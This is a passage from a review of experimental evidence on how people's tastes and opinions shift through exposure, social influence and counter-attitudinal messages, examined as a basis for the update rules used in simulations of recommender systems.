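| Lowest | 0.67 | −0.60 |
| Middle | 0.81 | −0.47 |
| Highest | 0.96 | −0.57 |

Liking for positive words rose 0.29 points between the lowest and highest exposure frequencies, while the change for negative words was too small to distinguish from chance. Mrkva and Van Boven argue that frequent items stand out more, which makes people like them more but also makes their opinions of them more extreme. In their account, these two effects cancel out for negative words.

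Repeated exposure can make people like art less. In a 1972 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, people who initially disliked abstract paintings liked them less after seeing them repeatedly. *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar result for paintings by Thomas Kinkade, a commercially successful artist whom critics tend to despise. Students who had seen his paintings repeatedly during lectures liked them less than students who had not. Repeated viewing may have given the students time to notice the paintings' flaws.

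Mild dislike seems easier to overcome. Ratings of Zajonc's words, characters and photographs all started slightly below neutral and still rose. He also cites a study in which listeners found unfamiliar rhythms unpleasant at first, then came to like them, and became indifferent after further repetition.

His article opens with a news report about a student who attended a speech class for two months inside a large black bag. The professor said the other students' hostility turned to curiosity and finally to friendship. Curmei and colleagues call this a classical experiment, but there was no comparison class, and the other students had two months to interact with the person in the bag.

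### Acquired tastes

The clearest examples of people learning to like something through experience involve food. In 1982, Leann Birch and Diane Marlin gave two-year-olds unfamiliar cheeses or fruits to taste, offering some foods as many as 20 times over several weeks. The more often the children had tasted a food, the more likely they were to choose it. In a later experiment, Birch and her colleagues let children taste some new fruits and only look at others. Looking at a fruit made the children like its appearance more, but they had to taste it to like its taste more.

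This distinction matters for simulators in which exposure alone changes a user's preferences. A viewer who repeatedly sees a film's poster may come to like the poster, and perhaps click on it, without coming to like the film.

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker offered a different account of acquired taste in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They argued that a person who listens to a lot of music becomes better at appreciating it. Her underlying desire to enjoy music stays the same, but her skill lets her get more enjoyment from each hour of listening, so she listens more.

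Stigler and Becker's account and the drift rule both predict that someone who has heard a lot of jazz will play more of it, so a service's records could look identical under either. Under the drift rule, her taste has moved toward jazz and away from whatever she liked before. Under Stigler and Becker's account, she can enjoy her old favourites as much as ever, and her new skill is an improvement by her original standards. If so, the second service in the streaming example might be teaching its viewer to appreciate action films, and her longer viewing would be partly a benefit to her. But exposure does not always help, since Stigler and Becker also described harmful addictions, in which past consumption reduces the enjoyment a person gets from the same amount later.

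The best evidence on how long such habits last comes from supermarket shopping. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow, 2012) studied about 38,000 American households and 238 categories of packaged goods. The leading brand in a category often differs from state to state, so the study compared people who had moved between states with lifelong residents of either state.

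Soon after moving, migrants had closed about 60% of the gap between the buying habits of their old state and those of their new one. The remaining 40% closed slowly, with half of it left after 20 years and a measurable difference after 50. The comparison holds only if migrants started out with much the same habits as the people they left behind.

The rapid part of the change need not involve taste, because shops in the new state have different prices, displays and stock. The slow part is a better guide to how preferences drift. If half of a gap takes at least 20 years to close, γ is at most about 3.4% per year. Sanna Passino and colleagues' fitted value for Spotify, 0.36 per quarter, would close half the gap in under five months, but it also includes the effect of changes in what listeners are offered, the equivalent of different brands on a shop's shelves.

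### Which predictions of the drift rule survive?

Experimenters usually collect ratings within minutes of the last showing, so most of this research can't show whether an increase in liking lasts. Zajonc listed the effect's stability as an open question. He mentioned a 1937 study by Abraham Maslow in which people saw the same paintings on four successive days. Six days later, they still preferred them to unfamiliar paintings by the same artists. The shopping data cover decades, but they concern brands that people had bought and used many times.

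| Prediction of the drift rule | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Each showing closes the same fraction of the remaining distance | Roughly fits ratings for up to about 25 showings, but the fraction varies with attention and liking levels off well below the maximum |
| Liking never falls with repetition | Contradicted for images and for songs |
| Liking spreads to similar items | Supported for letter strings, untested here for films and news |
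| Disliked items gain the most | Contradicted for negative words and some paintings, though mildly disliked items can gain |
| A change lasts until other items reverse it | Untested for brief exposure, while brand habits can last for decades |

The second row matters most for steering. If a person tires of what she sees, a greedy service would have to keep finding something else to show her, instead of keeping her near one item indefinitely.

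How much of an obstacle this is depends on what she tires of. If she gets bored only with particular films, a service with a large catalogue can keep showing her new action films, and its influence on her taste need not weaken. If she gets bored with action films in general, the reward from her new taste will shrink the longer the service keeps showing them to her, and she may go back to quiet dramas on her own. The experiments on repetition mostly track liking for a single word, picture or song, so they don't show whether people also tire of a whole genre.

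## Do people average opinions and stay anchored to their first view?

The averaging models assume that people average the opinions they encounter and, in Friedkin and Johnsen's version, stay attached to the opinion they started with. Experiments on repeated exposure can't test either idea, because participants rate words or pictures without seeing anyone else's opinion. Experiments on social influence come closer, because people answer a question, see what others answered, and then answer again. Chacoma and Zanette (2015), in *Opinion Formation by Social Influence*, ran such an experiment because they thought that opinion models largely lacked an empirical basis and were little more than metaphors.

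The sessions are usually short. In an experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), people estimated a number or a percentage, then revised their estimate twice, each time after seeing the latest average answer of their neighbours in a network. They had one minute for each answer, and the session took twelve minutes.

### Averaging or reasoning?

People who average opinions can count the same information twice. Suppose two friends tell a viewer that a film is good, but both are repeating the same review. If she averages their opinions, she treats the review as two separate recommendations. A Bayesian learner, who weighs evidence by the rules of probability, works out that the friends share a source and counts the review once.

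Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, looked for both kinds of learner among 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, and 350 students at a selective university in Mexico City. The experimenters showed seven players at a time two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue ones and the other with the colours reversed, and chose one at random. Each player guessed which bag it was from a private clue that was correct five times out of seven. The players then saw their neighbours' guesses on a map of the network and guessed again, for about six rounds on average. In India, the prize for a correct guess plus the participation fee came to just under a day's wage.

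Players could only guess one bag or the other, so a DeGroot player in this study adopts the majority view among her own and her neighbours' last guesses. The best-fitting share of Bayesian players was 10% in India and 50% in Mexico, with DeGroot players making up the rest. These estimates are rough, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points, so the Bayesian share in India could plausibly be anything from zero to about a third.

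The two samples differed most when part of a network agreed on the wrong answer. Chandrasekhar and colleagues define a "clan" as a set of players who each have more links inside the set than outside it. If clan members all follow the majority and agree on the wrong bag, they never change their answer. When Bayesian reasoning would have led to a change, Indian clans stayed wrong 95% of the time and Mexican clans 30% of the time. *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) later corrected the theory of when a Bayesian should copy a better-informed neighbour. The correction affects the prediction for only one of the 21 network positions and does not change the estimates.

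In three online experiments by Oktar, Lombrozo and Griffiths (2024), participants saw a summary of many people's opinions. According to *A Comment on "Learning from Aggregated Opinion"*, a Bayesian model best predicted how they revised their own opinions overall, although simpler rules fitted a substantial share of participants better. Seeing a summary may make it easier to reason well because people don't have to trace who influenced whom.

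The difference between the two types matters for steering because showing a Bayesian user the same article ten times would move her no further than showing it once.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues didn't include a third type of player who stays attached to her first guess. Some of the clans that stayed wrong might have contained such players, since an anchored player and a majority follower would both keep a first guess that their neighbours shared. But Indian players responded 93% of the time to changes by neighbours who could not have told them anything new. If most of them had been strongly attached to their first guess, they would probably have responded less often.

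### Thirty groups and fifteen dilemmas

The main evidence that people stay anchored to their first view comes from small-group discussions. Friedkin and Johnsen took a standard experiment, in which people record their opinions before and after a discussion, and added a question about who had influenced them. Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016), in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, used this method with 30 groups of four American undergraduates, who discussed 15 dilemmas face to face. Each dilemma offered a risky option with a high payoff and a safer one with a low payoff. The students stated how confident they would need to be, from 0 to 100, to take the risk. Discussions lasted 3 to 27 minutes.

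After each discussion, the students divided 100 "influence units" among the four group members, including themselves, to show how much each person's opinion had affected their own. If a student kept 60 units for herself, the model gives her a self-weight of 0.6 and assumes that her susceptibility is 1 minus that, or 0.4. Each new opinion is then 60% her first opinion, 24% her current one and 16% the opinions of the others. The self-weight therefore determines both how slowly her opinion changes and how strongly it stays anchored to her first one.

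Friedkin and colleagues predicted each student's final opinion without fitting any parameters to the results. The predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the 1,800 final opinions, accounting for about 76% of the variation. That correlation can be high just because many people end up near where they started, so the correlation between predicted and actual changes in opinion is more informative. It was 0.81, accounting for about 66% of the variation.

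This is a good fit, but the students reported the weights after the discussion, when they already knew whose position they had moved toward. A student who went from 30 to 70 and ended up agreeing with a classmate would probably say the classmate had influenced her a lot. The model would then explain her change of opinion partly with her own description of it.

The results also suggest that the model gives the initial opinion too much weight. When Friedkin and colleagues predicted students' final opinions from the model's forecasts and the students' initial opinions, the initial opinion had a negative coefficient, −0.28. By their equation, if the model forecast a move from 30 to 40, the student would typically move to about 45.

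The groups reached consensus in 63% of the discussions, but in the model, people who start with different opinions and all keep some attachment to them can get close but never fully agree. The experimenters had put the groups under either high or low pressure to agree, so some students may have written down the group's answer without being entirely convinced. If so, their first opinions might have reappeared a week later, but nobody asked them again.

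On average, students kept about 64 of the 100 units for themselves, which gives a susceptibility of 0.36. Davidson and Ye cite this line of research to support using the Friedkin–Johnsen model, but the users in their main simulations had a susceptibility of 0.9. With a susceptibility of 0.36, a viewer who started at 0.4 and heard only from a recommender that kept showing her films at 1.0 would settle at about 0.50.

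Susceptibility also changed during the experiment. Students who had influenced their group more on earlier issues kept more units for themselves on later ones. On the second issue, a student whose share of the group's influence had been 10 percentage points higher kept about 5 more units. By the fifteenth, the difference was about 17 units. Susceptibility seems to have depended partly on a student's role in the group, so the susceptibility measured here may not carry over to a feed, where users have no group to persuade.

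Bullo (2018), in *On the Dynamics of Opinions and Influence Systems*, describes a follow-up that he and Friedkin published in 2017, using questions with a correct answer. One was to find the chance that at least one of two medical teams discovers a cure. The first team must solve two problems, with chances of 60% and 45%, and the second must solve three, with chances of 80%, 85% and 95%, so the answer is 74%. Bullo reports that the Friedkin–Johnsen model does much to explain how groups arrive at the truth. But a student who has calculated the answer has a good reason to keep it, and the others have a good reason to adopt it once she shows them the calculation. In the model, this would appear as high self-weight for her and low self-weight for them, although neither has much to do with loyalty to a first opinion.

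*Mathematical Structures in Group Decision-Making on Resource Allocation Distributions* extends this research to opinions that consist of several numbers. One example is a recommended diet, divided by percentage among fruit or vegetables, grains and meat. This is closer in form to how a listener divides her time among genres, though the groups were still deciding what to recommend rather than what they liked.

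### Other rules that fit the same answers

A *weighted median* removes the extra pull that averaging gives to extreme opinions. Each person sorts all the opinions, including her own, from lowest to highest and adopts the one at which the running total of weights passes one half.

Suppose someone whose opinion is 40 gives it a weight of 0.4 and gives a weight of 0.3 to each of two friends' opinions, 50 and 100. The weighted average is 61, but the weighted median is 50. If the second friend's opinion moves from 100 to 60, the average falls to 49 and the median stays at 50.

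Wenjun Mei, Bullo and co-authors proposed this rule in 2022. They reported that it predicted people's revisions in an online estimation experiment more accurately than averaging did. Results from the guessing game in India and Mexico can't be used to distinguish the two rules, because with only two possible answers the majority view is also the median.

The group discussions give some support to both the median and averaging rules. About 32% ended in consensus on an opinion that a member had held at the start. A median rule produces this easily because it normally picks an opinion that someone already holds, whereas an average would match one exactly only by chance. Another 31% ended in consensus on a compromise that nobody had started with, which looks more like averaging.

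Under the median rule, a viewer who gives her own opinion more than half the weight won't change it, whatever films she sees. If she gives a single film more than half, she adopts its position at once. When several films share the weight, making the most extreme one more extreme has no effect on her, but a recommender can move her a long way by getting most of the weight onto films with the same position.

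Average weights can also hide people who don't move at all. If six people in ten keep their first estimate and the other four go halfway to the advice, the average shift is 20% of the gap, the same as if everyone had moved by a fifth. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found in 2009 that people who revise an estimate after seeing someone else's tend to either choose one of the two or average them. Some of Friedkin and colleagues' students kept all 100 units for themselves, and this became more common on later issues. A simulation that gives every user the average susceptibility would move everyone a little, whereas some real people might move a lot and others not at all.

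### Anchored, or only slow?

Friedkin and colleagues recorded opinions only before and after each discussion. Suppose a student moves from 40 to 50 while the others stay at 100. She may have an anchor that stops her at 50, or she may have no anchor, move 1.8% of the remaining distance with each of ten exchanges, and still be moving when the discussion ends. Friedkin and colleagues treat the final opinions as settled because the discussions went on until the groups reported either agreement or a disagreement they couldn't resolve. But people may also stop talking because they are tired or have made all their arguments. The 15 issues can't be treated as one long experiment, because the students formed a new opinion on each.

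Recording every revision helps only if the experiment is long enough. The table follows two viewers who start at 0.4 and see only films at 1.0. The slow viewer moves 2% of the remaining distance toward 1.0 with each film. The anchored viewer weights her innate opinion at 0.03, her present opinion at 0.95 and the film at 0.02.

| Films watched | Slow viewer | Anchored viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.412 | 0.412 |
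| 3 | 0.435 | 0.434 |
| 6 | 0.468 | 0.464 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.64 |

After six films, about the length of the game in India and Mexico, the viewers' opinions are half a point apart on a 100-point scale, far less than most people's answers would vary from day to day. The gap reaches five points only after 22 films. If a service assumed the anchored viewer was just slow to change her opinion, it would expect to move her more than twice as far as it ever could.

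If people respond more strongly, the experiment can be shorter. With weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the anchored viewer is at 0.61 after three films, while one who drifts by a fifth of the remaining distance each time is at 0.69. But this comparison assumes that the drift rate stays constant. If the drifting viewer pays less attention to each new film, her steps could shrink so that she follows the anchored viewer's path and also stops at 0.64. Takács and colleagues found that people's second shifts are smaller than their first, which would fit either explanation.

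To tell these viewers apart, an experimenter has to stop trying to shift their tastes. Suppose the service switches after 20 films to films that match each viewer's current taste. The slow viewer stays at 0.60. The anchored viewer falls from 0.55 to about 0.45 over the next 40 films. A viewer who had reached 0.55 with shrinking steps would stay there. If an anchor is strong, one film might reveal it. With an innate weight of 0.3, a viewer whom the service had moved from 0.4 to 0.6 would drop to 0.54 after a single film at 0.6.

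How far people return to their first view would also show whether their innate opinion had drifted. If it had, a recommender could push a new taste for a few months and then profit from it. Otherwise, it would have to keep pushing to preserve that taste.

Friends could produce the same pattern as an anchor. If a viewer's friends are all still at 0.4 and she keeps listening to them, she will go back toward 0.4 even if her own first opinion no longer influences her. For a service that reaches only her, the two causes are much the same. A service that also moves her friends could remove the pull if it comes from them, but not if it comes from her first opinion. An experimenter could test this by exposing whole groups of friends in some conditions and single members in others.

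None of the experiments described here removed the influence and then checked whether people returned to their earlier opinions. The experiments' short length is only part of the problem, since watching 22 films at one an evening would take only about three weeks. The experiments also give people reasons to change their opinions that a film doesn't. In the guessing game, another player's answer is evidence about which bag the experimenters chose, and players earn money for guessing correctly. In a group discussion, other people can explain their reasons and may be waiting for everyone to agree. An action film gives a viewer no evidence that her liking for quiet dramas is a mistake, and it puts no social pressure on her to change it. A susceptibility of 0.36 measured among four students in a room is therefore a weak basis for predicting how far a feed could shift her preferences in a year.

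## Do people move toward, ignore or recoil from views they reject?

Four classmates discussing a dilemma may never hear a view that any of them finds unacceptable, but a recommender can show its users almost anything. A modeller therefore also needs to know how people respond to content they strongly disagree with, and the update rules differ most in how they represent this response.

An *influence-response function* is a curve that shows how far, and in which direction, a person moves at each initial distance from a message. It makes the rules easy to compare. The table shows three examples on a scale from 0 to 1. The averaging rule moves people a fifth of the way to any message. The bounded-confidence rule does the same, but only for messages within a distance of 0.4. Under the repulsion rule, influence weakens steadily with distance, and beyond 0.5 people move away from the message.

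| Distance to the message | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Bounded confidence | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Repulsion | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.14 |

The three rules give almost identical predictions at a distance of 0.1, so an experiment can distinguish them only if many people see messages from the far side of the scale.

### One stranger's opinion at a time

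Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, tried to trace this curve. They asked sociology students at the University of Groningen for their opinions on 31 issues, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each student then saw one other person's opinion on one of the issues and gave their own opinion again. This was repeated seven to nine times, with a new person and a new issue each time. The students knew nothing else about the other person, and none of the issues had a correct answer.

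The analysis covers 617 exposures of 89 students. Each extra point of distance between a student's opinion and the other person's added about 0.34 points to the average shift toward the other opinion, and the curve had no statistically significant bend. In the fitted model, a student 50 points away moves about 10 points closer, and one 90 points away moves about 19. Students who already agreed with the other person moved about 4 points away on average, but any change from an identical opinion counts as a move away.

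In a second study, Takács and colleagues tested whether people recoil from the opinions of those they dislike, even if distance in opinion alone doesn't repel them. They gave 100 students reasons to dislike some of their partners. A student might learn that her partner had betrayed her in a game, had chosen to send her an insulting message or was studying a different subject. Across 850 interactions, 8.7% of first responses moved away from the partner's opinion in the disliking condition, compared with 7.4% in the control condition. About a third moved toward it in both conditions.

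The dislike was mild. Partners in the disliking condition scored an average of 57 on a scale where 50 was neutral, compared with 60 in the control condition. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people respond to someone they detest.

The curve in the second study's control condition was less regular. The predicted shift was about 6 points at a distance of 40, 8 points at 60 and 16 points at 80, so it levelled off in the middle of the range and then increased again. It stayed positive even at large distances, where a repulsion rule would require it to be negative.

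The same data allow a test of bounded confidence, the idea that people ignore opinions far from their own. Students kept their first answer in more than half of the interactions, but large distance doesn't seem to have been the reason. If it had been, unchanged answers should have been most common when the other opinion was far away. Instead, 75% of students kept their answer when the other opinion was in the closest quarter of distances, and about 51% did so in each of the other ranges that Takács and colleagues compared.

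### Political arguments on Facebook

For *Polarization on Social Media*, Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024) sought people with stronger opinions, using Facebook advertisements to recruit 199 people in the Netherlands who were interested in politics. Each participant read screenshots of Facebook posts containing short arguments about development aid and about tax deals with multinational companies. Participants marked their own opinion on a slider before and after reading, and said where they thought the argument stood.

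The researchers fitted a formula that can produce several of the competing curves:

change in opinion = α × (1 − γ × distance) × (argument − opinion)

Here α is the persuasiveness of the argument, and γ sets how quickly influence fades with distance. If γ is 0, the curve is a straight line. If γ is between 0 and 1, distant arguments still attract, but less than the straight line would predict. If γ is above 1, arguments further away than 1/γ repel.

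The estimates were about 0.21 for α and 1.24 for γ, so repulsion starts when the reader and the argument are about 80% of the scale apart. The fitted shifts are small at every distance. The largest shift toward an argument is about 4% of the scale, at a distance of 40%. When the two are at opposite ends, the reader moves away by 5%.

Keijzer and colleagues call the evidence for repulsion weak, and there are two further reasons for caution. A simpler model with no distance effect predicted the responses about equally well. The formula also can't level off at zero, so if influence reaches zero before the end of the scale, the formula makes it negative from there on, even if real readers just stop responding. The researchers could not make a valid statistical comparison with a bounded-confidence model, so the negative part of the curve may partly reflect the choice of formula.

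The wording of the arguments had a clearer effect. Half of the participants read versions with words about harm and fairness, which tend to appeal to the left, and the others read versions with words about loyalty, authority and purity, which tend to appeal more to the right. The model predicted that readers would move toward an argument whose wording suited their politics, however far it was from their own view. It predicted that the most right-wing readers of the harm-and-fairness versions would move away, even from arguments they largely agreed with.

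A week later, 62 participants answered again. The effect of the wording had mostly disappeared, while the effect of the arguments seemed to have grown. The estimated start of repulsion was now 73% of the scale. The sample was small, but some of the immediate recoil may have been a brief reaction to the other side's vocabulary.

In a second study, 272 people read posts that participants in the first study had written. This time, about a third of them saw no argument on one of the two topics. People who saw an argument changed their opinions no more than those who didn't. Keijzer and colleagues conclude that influence depends partly on how close people feel to the writer's ideology, but only this study measured that closeness, and its estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero.

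The researchers then used the first study's estimates in a simulation of a personalised social network. Each of 50 simulated users hears only from a set number of the people closest to her in opinion. Under an invented rule in which repulsion starts at moderate differences of opinion, letting users hear from more people can split the population into two extreme camps. With the study's estimates, hearing from more people made opinions less polarised over 10,000 runs.

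This result depends on the users' initial opinions, which were spread evenly over the scale, so only 4% of random pairs were more than 80% of the scale apart. If half the users had started near each end, about half of all pairs would have been that far apart, and repulsion could have pushed users further apart much more often. Keijzer and colleagues acknowledge that a more polarised starting point could change the outcome.

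### The search for backfire

Political scientists have studied the same question mainly by correcting false beliefs. Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, gave 130 American undergraduates a mock news story in which President Bush defended the Iraq war. Some versions also described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the uncorrected story believed Iraq had such weapons, compared with 64% of those who read the correction.

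The study included only 33 conservatives. If they were evenly divided between the two versions, the difference is about five people. When Nyhan and Reifler tried a simplified version a few months later, the correction made conservatives less likely to hold the false belief. But they found another backfire effect when they corrected the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue. Among 60 conservatives, 36% of those who didn't see the correction agreed with the claim, compared with 67% of those who did. A correction about stem cell research had no significant effect on liberals, the group it was meant to challenge.

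*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) then reported five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, the kind of polarised issues where backfire seemed most likely, and no correction backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved the accuracy of liberals' beliefs on 85% of the issues and of conservatives' beliefs on 83%. Poynter (2016) reported that an earlier round with 36 issues had produced a single backfire effect, again about weapons in Iraq.

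In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan writes that later research and media coverage exaggerated how general his earlier finding was, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

Corrections deal with facts, and a person can accept a fact without changing her opinion. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, measured opinions as well. In one experiment, 1,170 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Two videos in favour of a higher wage raised opponents' preferred minimum by $0.60 an hour and supporters' by $1.40. Two videos against it lowered opponents' preferred minimum by $0.70 and supporters' by $1.70. Both groups moved toward the position in the videos, and supporters moved further in each case.

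In another experiment, 2,122 Americans answered questions about gun control shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, when many people were already thinking about the subject. About two thirds first saw graphs with evidence for or against gun control, and the rest saw none. Most of the effects were close to zero. The clearest exception was that evidence against gun control reduced support for stricter laws by about 7 percentage points among people who had supported them.

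With a third experiment, on the death penalty, the study produced 24 estimates, 23 of them in the direction of the evidence. These are group averages, so some individuals may still have recoiled. Guess and Coppock note that their method can reveal backlash but can't prove that it never happens.

### Unfair judges who still follow the evidence

The death penalty experiment revisits the 1979 study by Charles Lord and his colleagues, in which mixed evidence made both sides more extreme. Biased assimilation, in the psychologists' sense, can produce this result even in readers who move toward every piece of evidence, though many later researchers took it as a sign that unwelcome evidence strengthens people's views.

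Suppose a supporter of the death penalty thinks there is an 80% chance that it deters crime, while an opponent puts the chance at 20%. Each doubles the odds she gives her own view after reading a report that supports it, but treats an opposing report as weak and divides those odds by only 1.25. An opposing report on its own moves the supporter down to 76% and the opponent up to 24%. If both read one report on each side, they move further apart, to 86% and 14%, even though neither recoils from the report she disagrees with.

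Lord and his colleagues gave all their students mixed evidence, so they couldn't separate the two explanations. Guess and Coppock reused the original materials with 683 people but varied which pair of reports each person read. Some read two reports that the death penalty reduces crime, some read two that it increases crime, and others read mixed or inconclusive pairs.

Reading two reports in favour of deterrence rather than two against it made a difference of about one point on a seven-point scale of belief, for both supporters and opponents. Supporters responded more strongly to reports against deterrence, and opponents to reports in favour of it. This is the reverse of biased assimilation, although supporters who start near the top of the scale also have more room to move down than up.

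Mixed evidence didn't drive the two sides apart either. Compared with two inconclusive reports, it raised belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points in both groups, though among supporters the difference could be due to chance.

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) argues from a larger set of randomised trials that people on both sides of an issue normally change their views in the same direction and by roughly the same amount. Coppock (2016) had found in 20 earlier survey experiments that the changes were small and in most cases lasted at least ten days.

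Parallel updating, in which people with different views move by the same amount in the same direction, counts against repulsion but doesn't fit averaging very well either. If a message at 1.0 pulls people by a fixed fraction of the distance, someone at 0.2 should move four times as far as someone at 0.8. Under parallel updating, they might instead move to 0.25 and 0.85 and remain as far apart as before, so the influence-response function is a flat line above zero. Two camps can therefore stay divided for years while responding to the same evidence, without any recoil, confidence bound or innate opinion.

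The two kinds of experiment may produce different curves because they show people different things. The Groningen students saw a position, such as 60 out of 100, and a person who reaches that position has no reason to go further. An argument for a higher minimum wage gives people a reason to want more but doesn't specify where on the scale to stop. Most recommendation models represent every item as a position, but news articles and political videos might be better described as a push in one direction.

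### When error looks like recoil

People rarely give exactly the same answer twice, and these random changes account for some of the apparent evidence for backfire. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, measured this problem in two experiments, with 388 and 532 people. Participants rated their belief in 21 false claims, such as that the yeast spread Marmite consists mainly of meat, from 0 to 10 and rated them again three weeks later. Half of the participants saw a correction after their first rating.

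In the first experiment, an average of 12.7% of corrected participants raised their belief in a claim by at least two points, compared with 24.0% of participants who received no correction. The increases after correction are therefore not evidence of backfire. The second experiment gave a very similar result. No claim had a significantly higher rate of increased belief with a correction than without one.

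The rate varied a great deal between claims and was highest for those that uncorrected participants rated least consistently. This inconsistency accounted for 37% of the variation between claims in the first experiment and 53% in the second. People were no more likely to increase their belief in claims that they considered important or had believed strongly at first, whereas one would expect them to be more likely to do so if they were defending their worldview.

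The ends of a rating scale can also create false signs of backfire or hide real backfire. Someone who gives a false claim a 0 can only stay there or go up, so any random change in her answer will look like backfire. But a person at 0 who recoils from a message at 100 can't go below 0, so the researcher records no change. In Keijzer and colleagues' first study, 19% of initial answers were at one end or the other, and they used a statistical method that allows for hidden movement beyond the ends.

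Random error can also look like assimilation. Suppose a student's usual view is 50, but she answers 90 the first time. She then sees another person's opinion of 20 and answers 50. She seems to have moved 40 points toward a distant opinion, but she has only returned to her usual view. Such cases are most common at large distances, because an unusually extreme first answer tends to be further from everyone else's. They would make the influence-response function rise even if nobody influenced anyone.

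Neither of Takács and colleagues' studies had a group that answered twice without seeing another opinion, so error may have contributed to the slope of 0.34. It probably doesn't explain the whole slope, because in their second study moves toward the other opinion were more than four times as common as moves away. But the second study by Keijzer and colleagues did include such a group, and the effect of the arguments couldn't be distinguished from ordinary inconsistency.

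### Opposing tweets

The best-known evidence for recoil comes from a field experiment. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from the other political side. Republicans who followed a liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed a conservative one became slightly more liberal, but that change was small enough to be due to chance.

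The news site Inverse quotes the researchers' warning that opposing views may not increase polarisation in every setting. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* discusses the result alongside a two-month Facebook experiment, in which news from outlets on the other side reduced hostility between the parties.

Bail and colleagues' experiment compared people who followed an account with people who didn't. It didn't compare messages at different distances from a person's own views, so it doesn't trace an influence-response function. The Republicans may have been reacting to the messages' positions, to the people who wrote them or to a month of reminders that politics is a contest between two camps. The laboratory studies that found little recoil removed most of these cues. Takács and colleagues deliberately told students nothing about group membership,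 whereas partisan tweets contain many signs of it.

Other results also suggest that people recoil more from a view's source than from its distance from their own view. In Keijzer and colleagues' first study, some readers moved away from a position they shared when it was expressed in the wrong moral vocabulary. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, a correction increased reliance on a false claim when people had reason to distrust its source. One participant reasoned that if "they" said a deficit was not due to a sports arena, it probably was. This effect appeared when people answered in their own words, but not when they used rating scales.

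Most repulsion rules used for simulated recommenders can't represent this kind of recoil, because they calculate the push only from the positions of the user and the item. A model could represent it by also recording who made the item and whether the user distrusts them.

### What this means for the update rules

The geometric model of Hązła and colleagues fits these results worst. It pushes a person away from any message on the opposite side of neutral. In the death penalty experiment, every opponent started below the midpoint of the scale, yet reports supporting deterrence made them more inclined to believe in it. An attraction-repulsion rule like Jager and Amblard's is harder to exclude, because its repulsion threshold can be at 80% of the scale or beyond, where there are few observations and the end of the scale hides any movement.

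Bounded confidence has little support as a description of how people respond to what they read, but it may better describe what they choose to read. These experiments gave participants no choice about seeing the message, whereas a viewer can scroll past a film or article that looks unappealing. If she skips items far from her current preferences, a service would still have to shift those preferences in small steps, but because of what she clicks on rather than how she judges what she has seen.

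Averaging correctly predicts the direction of movement over most of the scale, but the size of the movement is much less certain. Suppose a service wants to move a viewer from 0.2 to at least 0.8, and she responds to films as people in these experiments responded to opinions and arguments. If her movement follows a straight line with a slope of 0.34, four films at 1.0 are enough. If it follows Keijzer and colleagues' fitted curve, she needs 30, because films at 1.0 barely affect her at first. The service can reduce this to 15 by showing her films about 0.4 above her current position until it reaches the end of the catalogue. If she starts at 0.15 instead, films at 1.0 push her away, and only the gradual approach works.

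These calculations assume that she responds to the fifteenth film as strongly as to the first, but Takács and colleagues found that shifts were already smaller at the second step. The calculations also use averages, although about half of the first responses in the Groningen experiments showed no change.

More recent research on backfire has looked at other outcomes. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* tested short videos that teach people to recognise manipulative techniques. The videos had some small unwanted effects, such as making people less confident that they could spot manipulation and more willing to share certain manipulative posts. Neither effect is a change of opinion, so they don't help a modeller choose the curve's shape beyond 80% of the scale. To measure that shape, an experimenter would need many people who start far from the message but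 not at the very end of the scale, several questions per opinion to reduce random error, and a comparison group that sees no message.

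## How much do real recommenders and persuaders change people?

In most experiments on opinion change, participants have to read the message, and the researcher measures the shift within minutes. To simulate a recommender, a modeller needs to know how much people change when they see an item in an ordinary feed, and how much of that change lasts. Curmei and colleagues set γ to 0.1 in their main simulations of mere exposure, and Rossi and colleagues gave each article a weight of 0.1 or 0.15. Researchers who run field experiments rarely report a step size, but they do report changes in reading habits and opinions, and some of these results are enough to estimate γ roughly.

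### The predicted rating beside the film

Many services show users a prediction of how much they will like an item. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) tested whether seeing this prediction affects the rating users then give. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers also showed most of them a made-up "system rating" of either 1.5 or 4.5.

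In the second experiment, a working recommender picked a show for each of 197 people, who saw a predicted rating that was either accurate, 1.5 points too high or 1.5 points too low. In the third, 61 people rated 40 jokes with predicted ratings beside them. The researchers had altered 30 of those predictions by up to 1.5 points. In every experiment, the highest and lowest versions of a prediction were 3 points apart.

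| Experiment | Difference in ratings between high and low predictions | Shift per point of prediction |
|---|---|---|
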